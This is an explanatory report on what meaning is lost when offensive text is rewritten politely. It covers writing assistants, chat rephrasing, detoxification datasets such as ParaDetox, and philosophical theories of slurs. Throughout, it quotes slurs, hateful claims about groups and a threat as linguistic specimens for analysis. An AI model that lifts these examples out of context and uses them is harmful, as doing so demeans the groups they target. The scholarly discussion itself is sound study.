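# What meaning is lost when harmful language is paraphrased into polite language

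## What does it mean to make harmful language polite?

Detoxification is the rewriting of an offensive text so that it no longer offends, while keeping as much of its content as possible. Editors, interpreters and clerks have long done this by hand. Language models now do it on phones, in game chats and in the preparation of training data for other models. The meaning sometimes survives, as people who soften a text usually assume. For example, "This bloody door is stuck" and "This door is stuck" report the same problem. In other cases the offensive words are essential to the point, and the polite version makes a weaker claim, a different claim or no claim at all.

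### Who rewrites, and why

Writing assistants turn a user's draft into courteous prose before anyone else reads it. *Evaluating Apple Intelligence's Writing Tools for Privacy* (2025) gives examples from the assistant built into Apple devices. Its professional setting turned "I am feeling grouchy" into "I am experiencing a state of discontent", and its friendly setting produced "I am feeling a little grumpy today". The friendly version added "a little" and "today", though the writer had put no limit on how strong the mood was or how long it had lasted. Another writer admitted feeling "greedy and wrong" for taking a minute to post. In the professional version, both feelings disappeared and the writer only felt compelled to share some thoughts.

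Platforms rewrite messages to keep a conversation going. Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026) announced that the game platform would rephrase profanity in live chat, where its filters had previously shown a row of hash marks. "Hurry tf up!" might become "Hurry up!". The company argues that if a player swears while warning a friend about a monster, blocking the message means the friend gets no warning. The system notifies everyone in the chat when it rephrases a message, and the sender still faces penalties for repeated swearing.

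Journalists may want the arguments without the abuse around them. *Politeness Man* (Chua, 2026) describes The Politer, a tool built over a lunch break at a coding workshop and not meant as a real product. It takes a social media thread, discards the insults, looks for the underlying arguments, builds the best version of them and presents them in a neutral report. Building the best version of an argument goes beyond paraphrase, because the people in the thread may never have put it so well.

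People who assemble training data rewrite harmful language so that models trained on it will produce less abuse. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite a collection of hate speech for this purpose. Given 25 tries at continuing a test prompt, the older model GPT2-XL produced something toxic for 54 per cent of prompts before training on the rewritten text and 18 per cent after. Developers also teach chatbots to rewrite their own output. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) presents a method by which a model detects and rewrites toxic passages in what it has generated, without human help. Because the original is a machine's draft, no speaker loses anything when it is changed.

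### Six kinds of harmful language

Most of these tools act on text that a person or a classifier has labelled "toxic", which is a broad label. According to *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer from Google's Jigsaw unit, defines toxic content as "rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language" that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. *TRuST*'s own definition covers hate speech, sexual harassment and abusive language, and it counts both plain profanity and psychological threats as abusive language. Researchers also apply related labels inconsistently. *Understanding Abuse* (2017) points out that one group classed racist and sexist remarks as insults while another classed similar remarks as hate speech. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025) still found no consensus on what abusive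 language is.

Anyone asking what a polite version loses has to separate at least six things, because the offence sits in a different place in each.

| Kind | Example | What offends |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity | "The damn bus is late." | A swear word, aimed at nobody |
| Personal insult | "My boss is an idiot." | A contemptuous word for one person |
| Slur | "A Boche has moved in upstairs." | A word that derogates people as members of a group |
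| Hateful claim about a group | "People from that valley are born thieves." | The claim itself, in ordinary words |
| Threat | "Pay up or I'll burn your shop down." | What the speaker undertakes to do |
| Description of abuse | "He called me worthless and locked me in." | The events, which are someone else's doing |

"Boche" is a term of abuse for Germans that dates from the two world wars. This report uses dated slurs as examples where possible, and masks the spelling where the exact word does not matter. Masking, like polite paraphrase, can lose meaning. *Detoxifying Text with MARCO* (Hallinan, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a paper on an automatic rewriting system, prints one slur against disabled people with an asterisk for its vowel, and adds that the data contain it uncensored. Only readers who already know the word can tell from the page what the system had to rewrite.

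The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pejorative Language* distinguishes insults from slurs by their effects. An insult causes its targets offence, whereas a slur derogates its targets even when none of them is there to hear it, such as at a rally. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) notes that a personal attack need not be related to the victim's identity.

A claim can be hateful without abusive words, so a rewriter can make the wording polite without removing any of the hatred. Shao and colleagues print a detoxified text in which a bookseller describes feeling uneasy whenever a Black man enters the shop.

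Descriptions of abuse are the most likely to be wrongly treated as language that needs to be made polite. One of the three test sets for MARCO came from Microaggressions.com, a blog where people anonymously post about prejudice they have encountered. One post quotes somebody who hates living in a place because "there's so many black people around". MARCO's version reads "so many people around". If the original speaker had asked for help with the wording, this rewrite would have changed the opinion expressed from one about race to one about crowding. As a version of the blog post, it is worse, because it removes the prejudice that the poster wanted others to see.

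### The layers of one sentence

A sentence carries several kinds of meaning, and a rewrite can keep some while dropping others. For example, an assistant might soften a tenant's complaint, "That idiot landlord let the damn heating fail again", to "The landlord let the heating fail again".

The polite version keeps almost all of the propositional content, which is what a sentence claims about the world and can be true or false. Both versions are true if the landlord let the heating fail again, and false if the radiators were warm all week. "Damn" adds nothing that anyone could check. The contempt in "idiot" is also separate from the claim about the heating. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar sentence, "That bastard Kresge was late for work yesterday", to which a speaker cannot sensibly add that Kresge is no bastard today because he arrived on time. In "Steve is not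 a bastard", however, the insult is part of what the speaker denies. "The landlord is an idiot" therefore can't be made polite in the same way as the tenant's sentence, because removing "idiot" would leave no claim. "Idiot", like "moron", arguably ascribes low intelligence as well as expressing scorn, in which case the polite version of the tenant's sentence also loses a small claim about the landlord.

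Besides making a claim, a speaker presupposes and implies things. A presupposition is something the speaker takes for granted, and one test for it is that it still holds when the sentence is negated. "The landlord did not let the heating fail again" still suggests an earlier failure because of the word "again", which the polite version keeps. Removing that word, as in "The landlord let the heating fail", would make the sentence no more polite and would lose the earlier failure. Implications are looser. "Idiot" suggests that the cause was incompetence, whereas "crook" would have suggested greed, and a housing officer deciding whom to call might want to know which the tenant suspected.

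Expressive content is the feeling or attitude that a word conveys without stating it. The logician Gottlob Frege called it colouring. In his example, "dog" and "cur" refer to the same animals, but only "cur" conveys contempt. Philosophers disagree over whether slurs work this way. The polite paraphrase removes most of the tenant's expressive content, although "again" still conveys some exasperation.

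Readers use social signals in a message to judge the sender's state. *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (Chen and Chen, 2026) measured how well they can still do so after a writing assistant has polished the message. For every ten per cent of a message that was rewritten, the toxicity signal fell by 9.7 per cent and the politeness signal by 7.8 per cent, while the signals for topic, sentiment, empathy and irony each fell by less than one per cent. Someone who checks a polished message only for its topic will therefore find almost nothing missing. Even a reader retrained on polished text recovered only 39 per cent of the lost toxicity signal, because messages that differed in hostility had become nearly the same text. Heavier rewriting may do more damage. Shao and colleagues concede that theirs can weaken sarcasm, emotional intensity and rhetoric.

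A speech act is what someone does in saying something. In the original, the tenant reports a failure and both blames and insults the landlord. In the polite version, the tenant still reports the failure and blames the landlord, but the insult is gone. "The heating has failed again" would only report the failure, without blaming anyone. The meaning of a threat lies almost entirely in the speech act, so changing "Pay up or I'll burn your shop down" to "Please pay soon" turns the threat into a request.

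The last layer is the record of who used which words. If the polite message replaces the original, the tenant appears to have written calmly, which would mislead a tribunal that had to decide whether the tenant was abusive. Roblox preserves part of this layer by telling everyone in the chat that a message was rephrased, but it doesn't show them what the sender typed. People who report others' words have a reason to soften them, because they can seem to share the speaker's opinion. An officer who writes "The tenant said that that idiot landlord let the heating fail" seems to agree that the landlord is an idiot. Quotation marks around "that idiot landlord" solve the problem, because the officer then mentions the words (talks about them) without using them to describe anyone.

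What the polite paraphrase loses depends on who reads it. A heating engineer needs the propositional content and the "again", and the paraphrase keeps both. A friend who wants to know how the tenant is coping learns much less from it.

A rewriter can change more in a longer account. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that when language models rewrote personal narratives, they shifted from telling events as they happened towards looking back on them in abstract terms. The rewrites also had fewer first-person words and fewer causal connectives such as "because". Causal connectives were lost even when the models were told to preserve the writer's voice. The study covered personal stories in general, not accounts of abuse in particular, but losing a "because" removes a causal claim from either.

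### Style and content

Researchers who work on automatic rewriting, a task known as style transfer, assume that a system can change a text's style (how it conveys something) without changing its content (what it conveys). The tenant's sentence makes that assumption look safe. Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger (2021) surveyed the field in *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* and placed offensiveness at the negative extreme of formality and politeness. On that view, abuse differs from civil speech roughly as "damn good" differs from "worthy of appreciation".

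Some of the survey's examples support this. "That is f\*\*king disgusting" becomes "That is repulsive", which loses little except its emotional intensity. In a stranger example, one system turned "what a f\*\*king circus this is" into "what a big circus this is", replacing a swear word that had nothing to do with size with one that describes size.

Troiano and colleagues also had doubts about the assumption. In their chart of styles, they put asterisks against attributes "on the fence between content and style", such as political slant, because altering them loses substantial content. Sentiment posed a similar problem, since changing "awesome pizza" to "awful pizza" reverses the opinion but keeps the manner of speaking. They concluded that an attribute is not a proper goal for style transfer if changing it always changes the content. By that reasoning, profanity is a fair target, but a hateful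 claim in plain words is not, because it has no offensive style to remove.

Hallinan and colleagues aim more narrowly to preserve only the "non-toxic meaning". By that standard, deleting "black" from the complaint about neighbours counts as a success. The aim suits a tool that suggests better wording to an author, who can refuse the suggestion, but it suits an archive poorly, and a reader who hears that a rewrite has "preserved the meaning" will probably expect more. Hallinan and colleagues also admit that toxic and non-toxic meaning are hard to separate, and that this difficulty may minimise the speech of marginalised groups.

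Language models can also change what a text says when nobody has asked for a change of tone. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that models told to make minimal edits to an essay, or to correct only its grammar, frequently changed the writer's conclusion. So even where a text could be made polite without losing meaning, the model rewriting it may change its content.

### Two ways of comparing meanings

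Embedding similarity is one way to check whether a rewrite keeps the original's content. A model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with related meanings tend to get similar lists. If each list is pictured as an arrow, the score is usually the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and falls as the angle grows. Shao and colleagues chose among candidate rewrites partly by this measure, and in their tests the rewrites averaged between 0.84 and 0.87 against the originals. The score measures overall resemblance but does not show where the texts differ. A rewrite that drops "damn" could score about the same as one that drops "again", though only the second has lost a fact.

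One text entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. "The landlord let the heating fail" entails "The heating failed", but not the reverse, because heating can fail through nobody's fault. A softened version may therefore be true whenever the original is and still leave out the accusation, so a careful check tests entailment in both directions. Troiano and colleagues describe a system that removed appeals to fear from arguments by writing several versions of each and keeping the one with the strongest entailment relation to the original. However, entailment concerns only truth. The tenant's angry sentence and its polite version entail each other, or very nearly, so the test does not detect the loss of the insult, the anger or the record of what the tenant typed.

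## Does a slur say the same thing as its polite counterpart?

The simplest way to make a slur polite is to replace it with its neutral counterpart, so that "A Boche has moved in upstairs" becomes "A German has moved in upstairs". Anyone who says the content is unchanged is relying, usually unknowingly, on a theory of what slurs mean. According to Nunberg's *The Social Life of Slurs* (2016), slurs entered the philosophical literature in 1973, when Michael Dummett used them to show that the grounds for applying a word can differ from the consequences of applying it. His example was "Boche". A speaker can apply it to anyone German, but doing so commits the speaker to the view that the person is barbarous and more prone to cruelty than other Europeans.

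### The neutral counterpart thesis

According to the neutral counterpart thesis, a slur and its neutral counterpart have the same extension, meaning they apply to exactly the same people. Replacing one with the other therefore doesn't change a sentence's truth conditions (the circumstances in which it would be true). *What Bigots Do Say* (Caso and Lo Guercio, 2016) calls theories that accept this thesis Neutral Counterpart Theories.

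Timothy Williamson gave the best-known defence of the thesis that a slur says the same thing as its polite counterpart, in a passage about the playwright Lessing that Foster (2024) quotes in *Busting the Ghost of Neutral Counterparts*. Williamson would not assert "Lessing was a Boche", because that would imply that Germans are cruel. But the implication can be false without making the sentence false. Similarly, "Helen is polite but honest" implies a contrast between politeness and honesty, but the sentence is true as long as Helen is both, even if there is no such contrast. Williamson calls this a conventional implicature, an implication that comes from a word's conventional meaning and doesn't affect whether the sentence is true.

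The thesis assumes that each slur has a neutral counterpart, and some may not. Falbo discusses several difficult cases in *Slurs, Neutral Counterparts, and What You Could Have Said*. "Southerner" covers far too many people to replace "hillbilly". One slur covers Italians, Spaniards and Portuguese, so replacing it with "Italian" adds a nationality that the speaker didn't specify. "Promiscuous woman" is the obvious replacement for "slut", but it still implies that there is a proper number of partners for a woman to have. The thesis is most plausible for slurs like "Boche", which refers to one nationality and has an obvious replacement, "German".

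### Five tests

Philosophers test the thesis by embedding a slur in a construction where the speaker no longer asserts the original sentence. If the contempt disappears along with the assertion, it was probably part of the claim; otherwise, it probably wasn't.

Negation is the simplest case. Someone who says "No Boche has moved in upstairs" denies that a German has moved in, but still derogates Germans. Insults such as "bastard" work differently, since denying that someone is a bastard also denies the scorn. Sometimes, though, negating a slur does reject the contempt. The speaker of "Lessing was German, but he was no Boche" can't be denying Lessing's nationality, so hearers take the negation to apply to the contempt. Camp (2014), in *The Semantics of Slurs*, points out that such a speaker exempts only Lessing and leaves the contempt for other Germans unchallenged. Replacing "Boche" with "German"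 here produces a contradiction, "Lessing was German, but he was no German".

A speaker who says "If a Boche moves in upstairs, I'm leaving" expresses contempt for Germans without claiming that one will move in. An "if" clause can normally cancel an assumption made later in the sentence. In Camp's example, "If John is a father, then his children don't live very close by", the second half on its own would commit the speaker to John having children, but the whole sentence doesn't. The "if" clause doesn't cancel a slur's contempt in this way, so "If the new tenant is one of those Germans, the landlord will regret letting to a Boche" is contemptuous whoever moves in. Insults again behave differently, since a speaker can consider John a saint and still promise to crush "the bastard" if John ever turns on him.

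Someone who asks "Has a Boche moved in upstairs?" derogates Germans without claiming anything. *The Semantics of Racial Slurs* (Hedger 2012) compares replies to this question with replies to "Could even Joe prove that?", which suggests that Joe is a poor logician. One can answer "Yes, but Joe is better at this than most people", granting that Joe could prove it while rejecting the suggestion. Answering the question about the Boche with "Yes, but Germans are not contemptible" is much stranger. In an email that Hedger reports in *Meaning and Racial Slurs*, Williamson objected that racism is far more serious than doubts about Joe's logic, and that "yes" sounds like an endorsement of everything in the question. Hedger answered with "Could even a black man prove that logical derivation?", which also implies something racist, yet "Yes, but blacks are just as good at logic as other people" is a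 natural reply. So a slur's contempt does seem harder to detach than an ordinary conventional implicature.

Indirect reports give the least consistent results. If a tenant says "the caretaker said that a Boche has moved in", hearers tend to blame the tenant as well as the caretaker. But in an example that Camp takes from the linguist Angelika Kratzer, a speaker who wants to marry Webster reports that their father screamed that he would not allow them to marry "that kraut Webster", and nobody supposes that the speaker despises Webster.

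Polite reports raise a different problem for the view that a slur and its polite counterpart mean the same thing. Hedger imagines a school board asking a witness what a racist professor told a class. Suppose the professor said "All Germans are Boches" (Hedger's example concerns another group). If the two words mean the same, the witness can accurately testify that the professor said all Germans are Germans, and the board learns nothing. Christopher Hom made a similar complaint about sentences that condemn bigotry. "Schools that treat Germans as Boches are bigoted" is a sensible accusation, but it stops being one if "Boches" is replaced with "Germans".

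The last test is whether a hearer can reject a slur's contempt by answering "That's false". In reply to "A Boche has moved in upstairs", this normally denies that a German has moved in. Camp observes that it leaves the contempt unchallenged, and that a hearer who objects to the contempt has to interrupt with something like "Hey, wait a minute!" In Hedger's view, however, when a speaker applies a slur to Barack Obama, a hearer who accepts that Obama is black can still reject the contempt by replying "I don't believe that!"

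Most of this evidence favours the neutral counterpart thesis, because the contempt usually remains even when the sentence no longer makes the claim. The exceptions under negation and in reports count against the simplest versions of the thesis. All of the evidence rests on philosophers' intuitions about words that few of them use. Hedger concedes that people disagree about whether slurring sentences are true. Nunberg calls such judgements "unacknowledged ethnographic hypotheses" and counters them with examples of real speech, such as the gay playwright Harvey Fierstein's remark on television that everybody loves to hate gay people, in which he used a slur instead of "gay people".

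### Contempt as an addition to the claim

Identity theories hold that a slur says the same thing as its polite counterpart. Their best evidence comes from people who have to act on what a bigot tells them. Camp imagines a bigot using a slur to shout how many people of a certain group are inside a burning building. If the words are "There are 26 Boches in that building", an unprejudiced firefighter learns that 26 Germans need rescuing. Similarly, a decent person should refuse a bet on whether a firm will hire a Boche, but if someone has accepted it, the payout depends only on whether the firm hires a German.

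On an identity theory, then, replacing "Boche" with "German" removes nothing that the speaker claimed. For Williamson, it removes an implication about Germans.

The main difficulty with saying that the two words apply to the same people, as Jeshion (2024) explains in *The Truth about Slurs*, is that since there are Germans, it follows that there are Boches, and most people would refuse to agree to that. The philosopher Mark Richard builds an argument on this refusal. If we grant that a racist's sentence is true, we must believe what it states, and then we think as the racist thinks. Jeshion finds this unconvincing and argues that the alternatives are worse. For example, theories on which slurs apply to nobody violate compositionality, the principle that a sentence's meaning depends on the meanings of its parts and how they combine. Camp offers another explanation for the reluctance. People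 pressed for a yes or no will usually admit that the sentence is true if the person belongs to the group, but they feel coerced because they had to give one verdict on two things.

Identity theories also have trouble with reports of thought. If Jane thinks that some of her students are German, then on Williamson's theory a bigot can truly report that Jane thinks some of them are Boches. Camp remarks that Jane would feel the bigot had wildly mischaracterised her state of mind. Williamson sees this as a problem for Frege's account of such reports, not for the identity thesis.

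Jeshion's own theory, Identity Expressivism, holds that a slur adds an attitude, whereas Williamson holds that it adds an implication. The speaker refers to Germans and expresses contempt for them as Germans, so the polite version loses the contempt. Expressivists took the idea from swear words. The philosopher David Kaplan compared "That damn Kaplan was promoted" with "Kaplan was promoted". The second follows from the first, but the reverse doesn't seem to hold, even though "damn" describes nothing. Kaplan therefore assessed such sentences in two ways. The "damn" sentence is descriptively correct if Kaplan was promoted and expressively correct if the speaker has the attitude it expresses. A sentence that is correct in both ways is "true-plus". A polite paraphrase preserves only the descriptive part. Hedger objects that a sincere racist's slurs would be true-plus, which sounds like approval.

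The linguist Christopher Potts uses numbers to represent the attitude a slur expresses, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. He writes ⟨a I b⟩, where a and b are people and I is an interval between −1 and 1 that represents how a feels about b. The full interval, [−1, 1], stands for indifference, and narrower intervals stand for stronger feelings. If Bill uses a slur for George, the record of the conversation might change from ⟨Bill [−1, 1] George⟩ to ⟨Bill [−0.5, 0] George⟩. The neutral counterpart would leave the interval unchanged, so the polite version loses the shift. The encyclopedia points out that Bill could produce the same shift by mentioning that George is late and badly dressed. The interval therefore shows that Bill dislikes George but not that he derogates him as a member of a group, which an expressivist like Jeshion includes in the attitude itself.

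On Hedger's purely expressivist view, a slur expresses an attitude and has no descriptive content, much like "sir". A waiter who tells a woman "Your dinner is ready, sir" has made a mistake but has not said anything false, because "sir" shows respect without describing anyone. "The new tenant is a Boche" would likewise show contempt and be neither true nor false. If this is right, the polite version not only drops the contempt but also adds a claim, since "The new tenant is German" can be true or false.

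Slurs do seem to classify people, though. Someone who calls an Italian by a slur for Hispanic people is factually wrong as well as offensive. Hedger replies that "sir" also has rules for proper use without describing anyone, and that a Swede offended by a slur usually aimed at black people would not have misunderstood the language. This explains the offence, but it is harder to see how the firefighter could learn anything about who is in the building from a word with no descriptive content.

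### Contempt as part of the claim

On Hom's theory, the contempt in a slur is part of what the speaker claims. Someone who applies a slur to a person claims that the person ought to suffer certain practices because of having certain properties, all because of belonging to the group that the neutral counterpart names. For "Boche", the claim might be that the person "ought to be kept out of public office, because of being cruel, all because of being German". The speaker needn't have these practices and properties in mind, because institutions and ideologies in the speaker's society determine them, just as experts fix the meaning of "elm" for people who can't tell an elm from a beech. Hom and Robert May later proposed a shorter definition, in which the speaker claims that the person deserves moral condemnation simply for belonging to the group.

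Nobody deserves such treatment for being German, so on this theory there are no Boches. Paraphrasing "Boche" as "German" can therefore change whether a sentence is true. It turns the false "Lessing was a Boche" into the true "Lessing was a German", and the true "Lessing was not a Boche" into the false "Lessing was not a German".

The theory suits people who want to answer a bigot with "There are no Boches, only Germans", and it lets the school board's witness explain what the professor claimed. Its main difficulty is with slurs embedded in larger sentences, such as the instruction "If there are any Boches among the applicants, do not hire them". If nobody is a Boche, the instruction never applies, and an unprejudiced manager should have no objection to it. Hom replies that the speaker also conversationally implies that Germans are inferior. But speakers can cancel conversational implications,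 and "I don't mean to imply anything bad about Germans" would not excuse this speaker. Hom's better reply is that merely uttering a slur can offend, whatever the sentence means. That would explain the offence, but much of it would then come from using the word rather than from what the speaker claims.

Camp thinks the theory makes bigots too ignorant. Hom and May hold that the moral facts are so basic that anyone who sincerely believes a slur applies to someone does not understand the word, though most people would say the bigot understands it very well.

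### Contempt as an assumption or a second act

Philippe Schlenker, and later Bianca Cepollaro, treated a slur's contempt as a presupposition. If someone asks "Was there a Boche on the train?" and nobody objects, the conversation continues as if everyone agreed that Germans are contemptible. "He has stopped beating his wife" similarly presupposes that he used to beat her, and "That's false" is a poor way to challenge either assumption. On this theory, the polite version removes an assumption that hearers would otherwise have to accept or challenge.

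Someone who reports another person's belief usually isn't committed to its presuppositions. "Frank believes that John stopped smoking, but John has never smoked" is coherent, whereas a reporter who uses a slur finds it much harder to add that there is nothing wrong with the group. Presupposition theorists reply that the assumption concerns the attitude of whoever is speaking, so the reporter is still committed to it. Camp allows that this may work for "damn", but the conditionals above count against it for slurs, since an "if" clause can make the scorn in "bastard" conditional but not the contempt in "Boche". It is also odd to say that someone who shouts a slur at a stranger takes agreement for granted, since such a speaker expects the stranger to disagree and wants to hurt them.

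Camp concludes that a speaker who uses a slur performs two speech acts. One classifies somebody as a member of a group, and the other endorses a perspective from which members of that group seem essentially different and inferior. A polite version keeps the classification but drops the endorsement. How much that matters depends on which act was the speaker's main purpose. Camp describes a bigot who tells a friend to hire two men from a certain group to clean up the yard. Here the classification matters most, so a polite version would convey nearly the whole instruction, though it would hide why the speaker thinks the group suitable for the job. If the speaker shouts the slur at someone whose background everyone already knows, nobody learns anything from the classification, and a polite version leaves out the contempt the speaker mainly meant to express.

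Because either act can be the main one, Camp can explain why the contempt sometimes falls under a negation or stays with the person whose words are being reported. Camp admits that this flexibility is also the theory's main weakness, since the theory predicts little unless one knows a lot about the conversation. As a possible test for a second act, Camp notes that a speaker can interrupt a sentence to insist on the slur, with something like "that's right, that's what I'm saying she is". But a speaker can insist on the word "battle" in the same way, and nobody thinks that "battle" involves a second speech act.

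### Banned words and other people's words

Luvell Anderson and Ernie Lepore argued that slurs offend because they are forbidden words, not because of what they mean. On this view, called prohibitionism, using a slur offends the people to whom the prohibition matters. Replacing it with a polite word loses no meaning, and the speaker only stops breaking a rule. The theory explains why slurs still offend in negations, conditionals and questions, since the word is forbidden there too. It also fits Beaver and Stanley's observation that slurs are "hyper-projective", meaning that some of their effects survive even quotation.

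Critics usually object that prohibitionists reverse cause and effect, since people presumably banned slurs because they were already offensive. Slurs can also derogate where nobody has banned them, for instance among members of the Ku Klux Klan. Anderson and Lepore can reply that breaking a well-known taboo signals a lot about the speaker. Camp answers that hearers react differently to other taboo words. If someone swears in front of a grandmother, a hearer may be embarrassed or angry, but does not feel implicated the way hearers of slurs often do.

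Lepore has since changed the account. *Slurring Words, Slurring Articulations* (Lepore 2022) attributes the offence to negative associations triggered by certain articulations of a slur (its sounds or spellings), not to the slur itself. This might explain why replacing a vowel with an asterisk makes a slur easier to print. *A Defense of Lexical Accounts of Slurs* (Antony 2025) objects that the sounds offend because hearers recognise them as a particular word. *Slurs, Inflammatory Language, and the Specificity Problem* (Jeshion 2025) objects that Lepore and his co-author Una Stojnić considered only theories with a single mechanism. A theory could use one mechanism for the contempt and another for the shock of hearing the word. That seems right, so a taboo may explain part of the offence even if slurs also express contempt.

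Nunberg's theory also places a slur's offensiveness outside its dictionary meaning. Bigots have their own customary name for a group, and a speaker who uses it instead of the ordinary one sides with them. In Falbo's summary, which reverses the usual explanation, slurs are offensive because bigots use them. On this theory, the polite version removes a signal of affiliation. The philosopher Renée Bolinger has a similar theory, on which a speaker who chooses a slur over its neutral counterpart signals approval of the attitudes associated with the slur.

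Both theories compare a slur with its neutral counterpart, which Falbo argues is often the wrong comparison. Suppose someone asks what Klaus is doing these days, and a friend replies "That Boche is on holiday". On Nunberg's and Bolinger's theories, the hearer must reason that the friend chose this over "That German is on holiday". But that answer would also have been peculiar and slightly offensive, since nobody had mentioned Klaus's nationality. The natural alternatives were "he" and "Klaus". Similarly, when a stranger shouts a slur at two men holding hands, "Hey, gay men!" would be an equally odd substitute, and the realistic alternative was to say nothing.

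A defender might reply that the neutral counterpart only has to be more acceptable than the slur, not the first alternative that comes to mind. Falbo answers that hearers would then need some way to pick it out over more obvious alternatives. They could do so if the language itself ranked the two words by how insulting they are, but then the words would differ in meaning, which Nunberg and Bolinger deny.

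Falbo's argument affects how anyone should rewrite a slur, though it doesn't show that a slur and its polite counterpart differ in what they claim. The polite version of "That Boche is on holiday" is "He's on holiday", which drops the nationality as well as the contempt. The shout in the street has no polite version, because the stranger had nothing to tell the two men that they didn't already know.

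### A different category

The theories so far mostly start with the group that a neutral word picks out and then add something bad. Foster calls this the "just-add-bad" assumption and argues that it is false. Foster begins with a milder pair of terms, "chick flick" and "romantic comedy". Many people called the 2016 remake of *Ghostbusters* a chick flick, though presumably nobody thought it was a romantic comedy. *Silver Linings Playbook* is arguably a romantic comedy but not a chick flick. So neither term can stand in for the other, although they overlap in the films they cover and the stereotypes associated with them.

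Foster collected dozens of online posts whose writers insist that not all members of a group deserve the slur for it, or apply the slur to people outside the group. In a test conversation, a father calls his daughter by a slur for lesbians, and the mother objects that she is bisexual. The father can retort "Whatever, she's still a..." and repeat the slur, and everyone understands him. If he had called her a lesbian who doesn't like boys, the same retort would make no sense, because he would be granting the objection and denying it at once. Foster concludes that ordinary bigots make exceptions, and that philosophers missed this because they concentrated on how the worst bigots use slurs.

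On Foster's theory, replacing a slur with its polite counterpart puts people in a different category. One of the milder posts, "I like redheads, but not gingers", would become a contradiction. A bigot who claims to hate only some members of a group would seem to hate all of them. The theory also casts doubt on Camp's bets. Two people who bet on the number of chick flicks in a DVD collection could easily quarrel over who had won, and Foster expects bigots who bet in slurs to do the same.

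Identity theorists can reply that these speakers are using the slurs loosely or metaphorically. Foster, who grew up around people who used slurs, finds this implausible because speakers generally know when they are using a metaphor, and these speakers show no sign of it. Camp's theory can explain "German, but no Boche" because the negation applies to the perspective. It has more trouble explaining cases where a speaker applies the slur to someone outside the group.

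Foster's examples come from real speech, which answers Nunberg's complaint about invented sentences. They show that people talk this way but not how often. Foster claims only that overlap should be the default assumption and has not ruled out the other theories. A cautious version of Foster's theory requires only that speakers believe the categories overlap, which would fit Hom's view that slurs apply to nobody. The firefighter example still supports the identity theorists on "Boche" itself, when speakers use it to mean any German. Foster's theory looks stronger for slurs that carry a detailed stereotype.

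### What each theory predicts

The table applies each theory to "The new tenant is a Boche" and its polite version, "The new tenant is German". The last column shows whether each sentence entails the other.

| Theory | What the polite version removes | Entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional implicature | An implication that Germans are cruel | Both ways |
| Identity Expressivism | An attitude of contempt for Germans | Both ways |
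| Pure expressivism | The same attitude, while adding a claim about nationality | None, because the original is neither true nor false |
| Truth-conditional theory | Part of the claim, that the tenant deserves ill-treatment for being German | From the slur to "German" only |
| Presupposition | An assumption that hearers must accept or challenge | Both ways, if one grants the assumption |
| Two speech acts | The speaker's endorsement of a demeaning perspective | Both ways, for the act of classifying |
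| Prohibitionism | A breach of a taboo, and no meaning | Both ways |
| Affiliation | A signal that the speaker sides with bigots | Both ways |
| Overlap | The category that the speaker had in mind, with its stereotypes | Neither way |

On every theory, the polite version loses the slur's characteristic offence and the evidence that the speaker chose that word. Even a prohibitionist, who thinks no meaning is lost, would accept that a reader of the polite version can't tell that the speaker broke a taboo. Whichever theory is correct, a reader who wants to know whether the new tenant's neighbour is a bigot can't find out from the polite version. Sentences that contrast the two words also become useless on every theory, because their polite versions are trivial or contradictory. "All Germans are Boches", for example, becomes "All Germans are Germans".

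The theories disagree about whether the polite version makes the same claim as the slur. In six of the nine rows it does, so someone who only needs to know where the tenant comes from can rely on the polite version. If Hom is right, the rewriter has replaced a false accusation with a true statement about nationality. If Foster is right, the polite version may be false of the person the speaker meant, or may extend a bigot's hostility to people the bigot would have exempted.

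## Which harmful sentences change their claim when they are made polite?

Philosophers mostly use sentences they have invented to test whether a slur and its polite counterpart make the same claim. People who build detoxification systems have had to ask a similar question about thousands of real sentences, because these systems learn from toxic sentences paired with acceptable versions that somebody has to write. *ParaDetox* (Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues, 2022) described the first large English collection of such pairs. Paid online workers wrote the polite versions, and they could refuse a sentence and give the reason "Removing the offense will change the meaning".

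### Three tasks and a way to refuse

The team took 7,000 toxic sentences each from Reddit, Twitter and a set of Wikipedia discussion comments that Jigsaw published. The sentences were 5 to 20 words or word pieces long.

In the first task, three workers were each asked to rewrite a sentence so that it didn't sound offensive but kept its meaning. Workers who couldn't do this could tick "I can't rewrite the text" and say why. Besides the reason about meaning, they could say that the text was meaningless, that it wasn't offensive, or something else. In the second task, workers compared each rewrite with its original and answered yes or no to "Do these sentences mean the same?" In the third, they read the rewrite alone and said whether it contained offences or swear words. Three to five people answered each yes-or-no question, and the team accepted an answer only if the combined votes gave it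 more than 90 per cent confidence.

Workers earned two cents for a page of five sentences, and only rewrites that passed both checks counted. A refusal counted only if at least one other worker refused the same sentence. These rules discouraged lazy refusals, but a worker who was the only one to notice a change of meaning earned nothing for reporting it.

The question about meaning left a lot to the worker's judgement. The team illustrated it with the pair "You realize that's stupid, don't you?" and "Do you realize that's wrong?" A decision can be wrong without being stupid, so a strict worker would answer no, but one who looked only for the same general meaning would answer yes.

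### Sentences without an accepted rewrite

Workers produced at least one accepted rewrite for 12,610 of the 21,000 sentences. The success rate was 71 per cent for Reddit and 66 per cent for Twitter, but only 44 per cent for Jigsaw (3,054 of 7,000 sentences).

A sentence is non-detoxifiable if its offence lies in what it claims, so that removing the offence changes the claim. Many of the other 8,390 sentences dropped out for different reasons. Some rewrites failed the check on meaning or toxicity, which may only mean that the worker did a poor job. In other cases the checkers disagreed too much for a confident answer. Workers also refused some sentences because they made no sense ("some stinks cannot be unstunk") or contained nothing offensive. The inoffensive group included a question about how students of colour can learn in an environment of white supremacy. The classifier that selected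 the sentences had flagged this complaint about racism as toxic.

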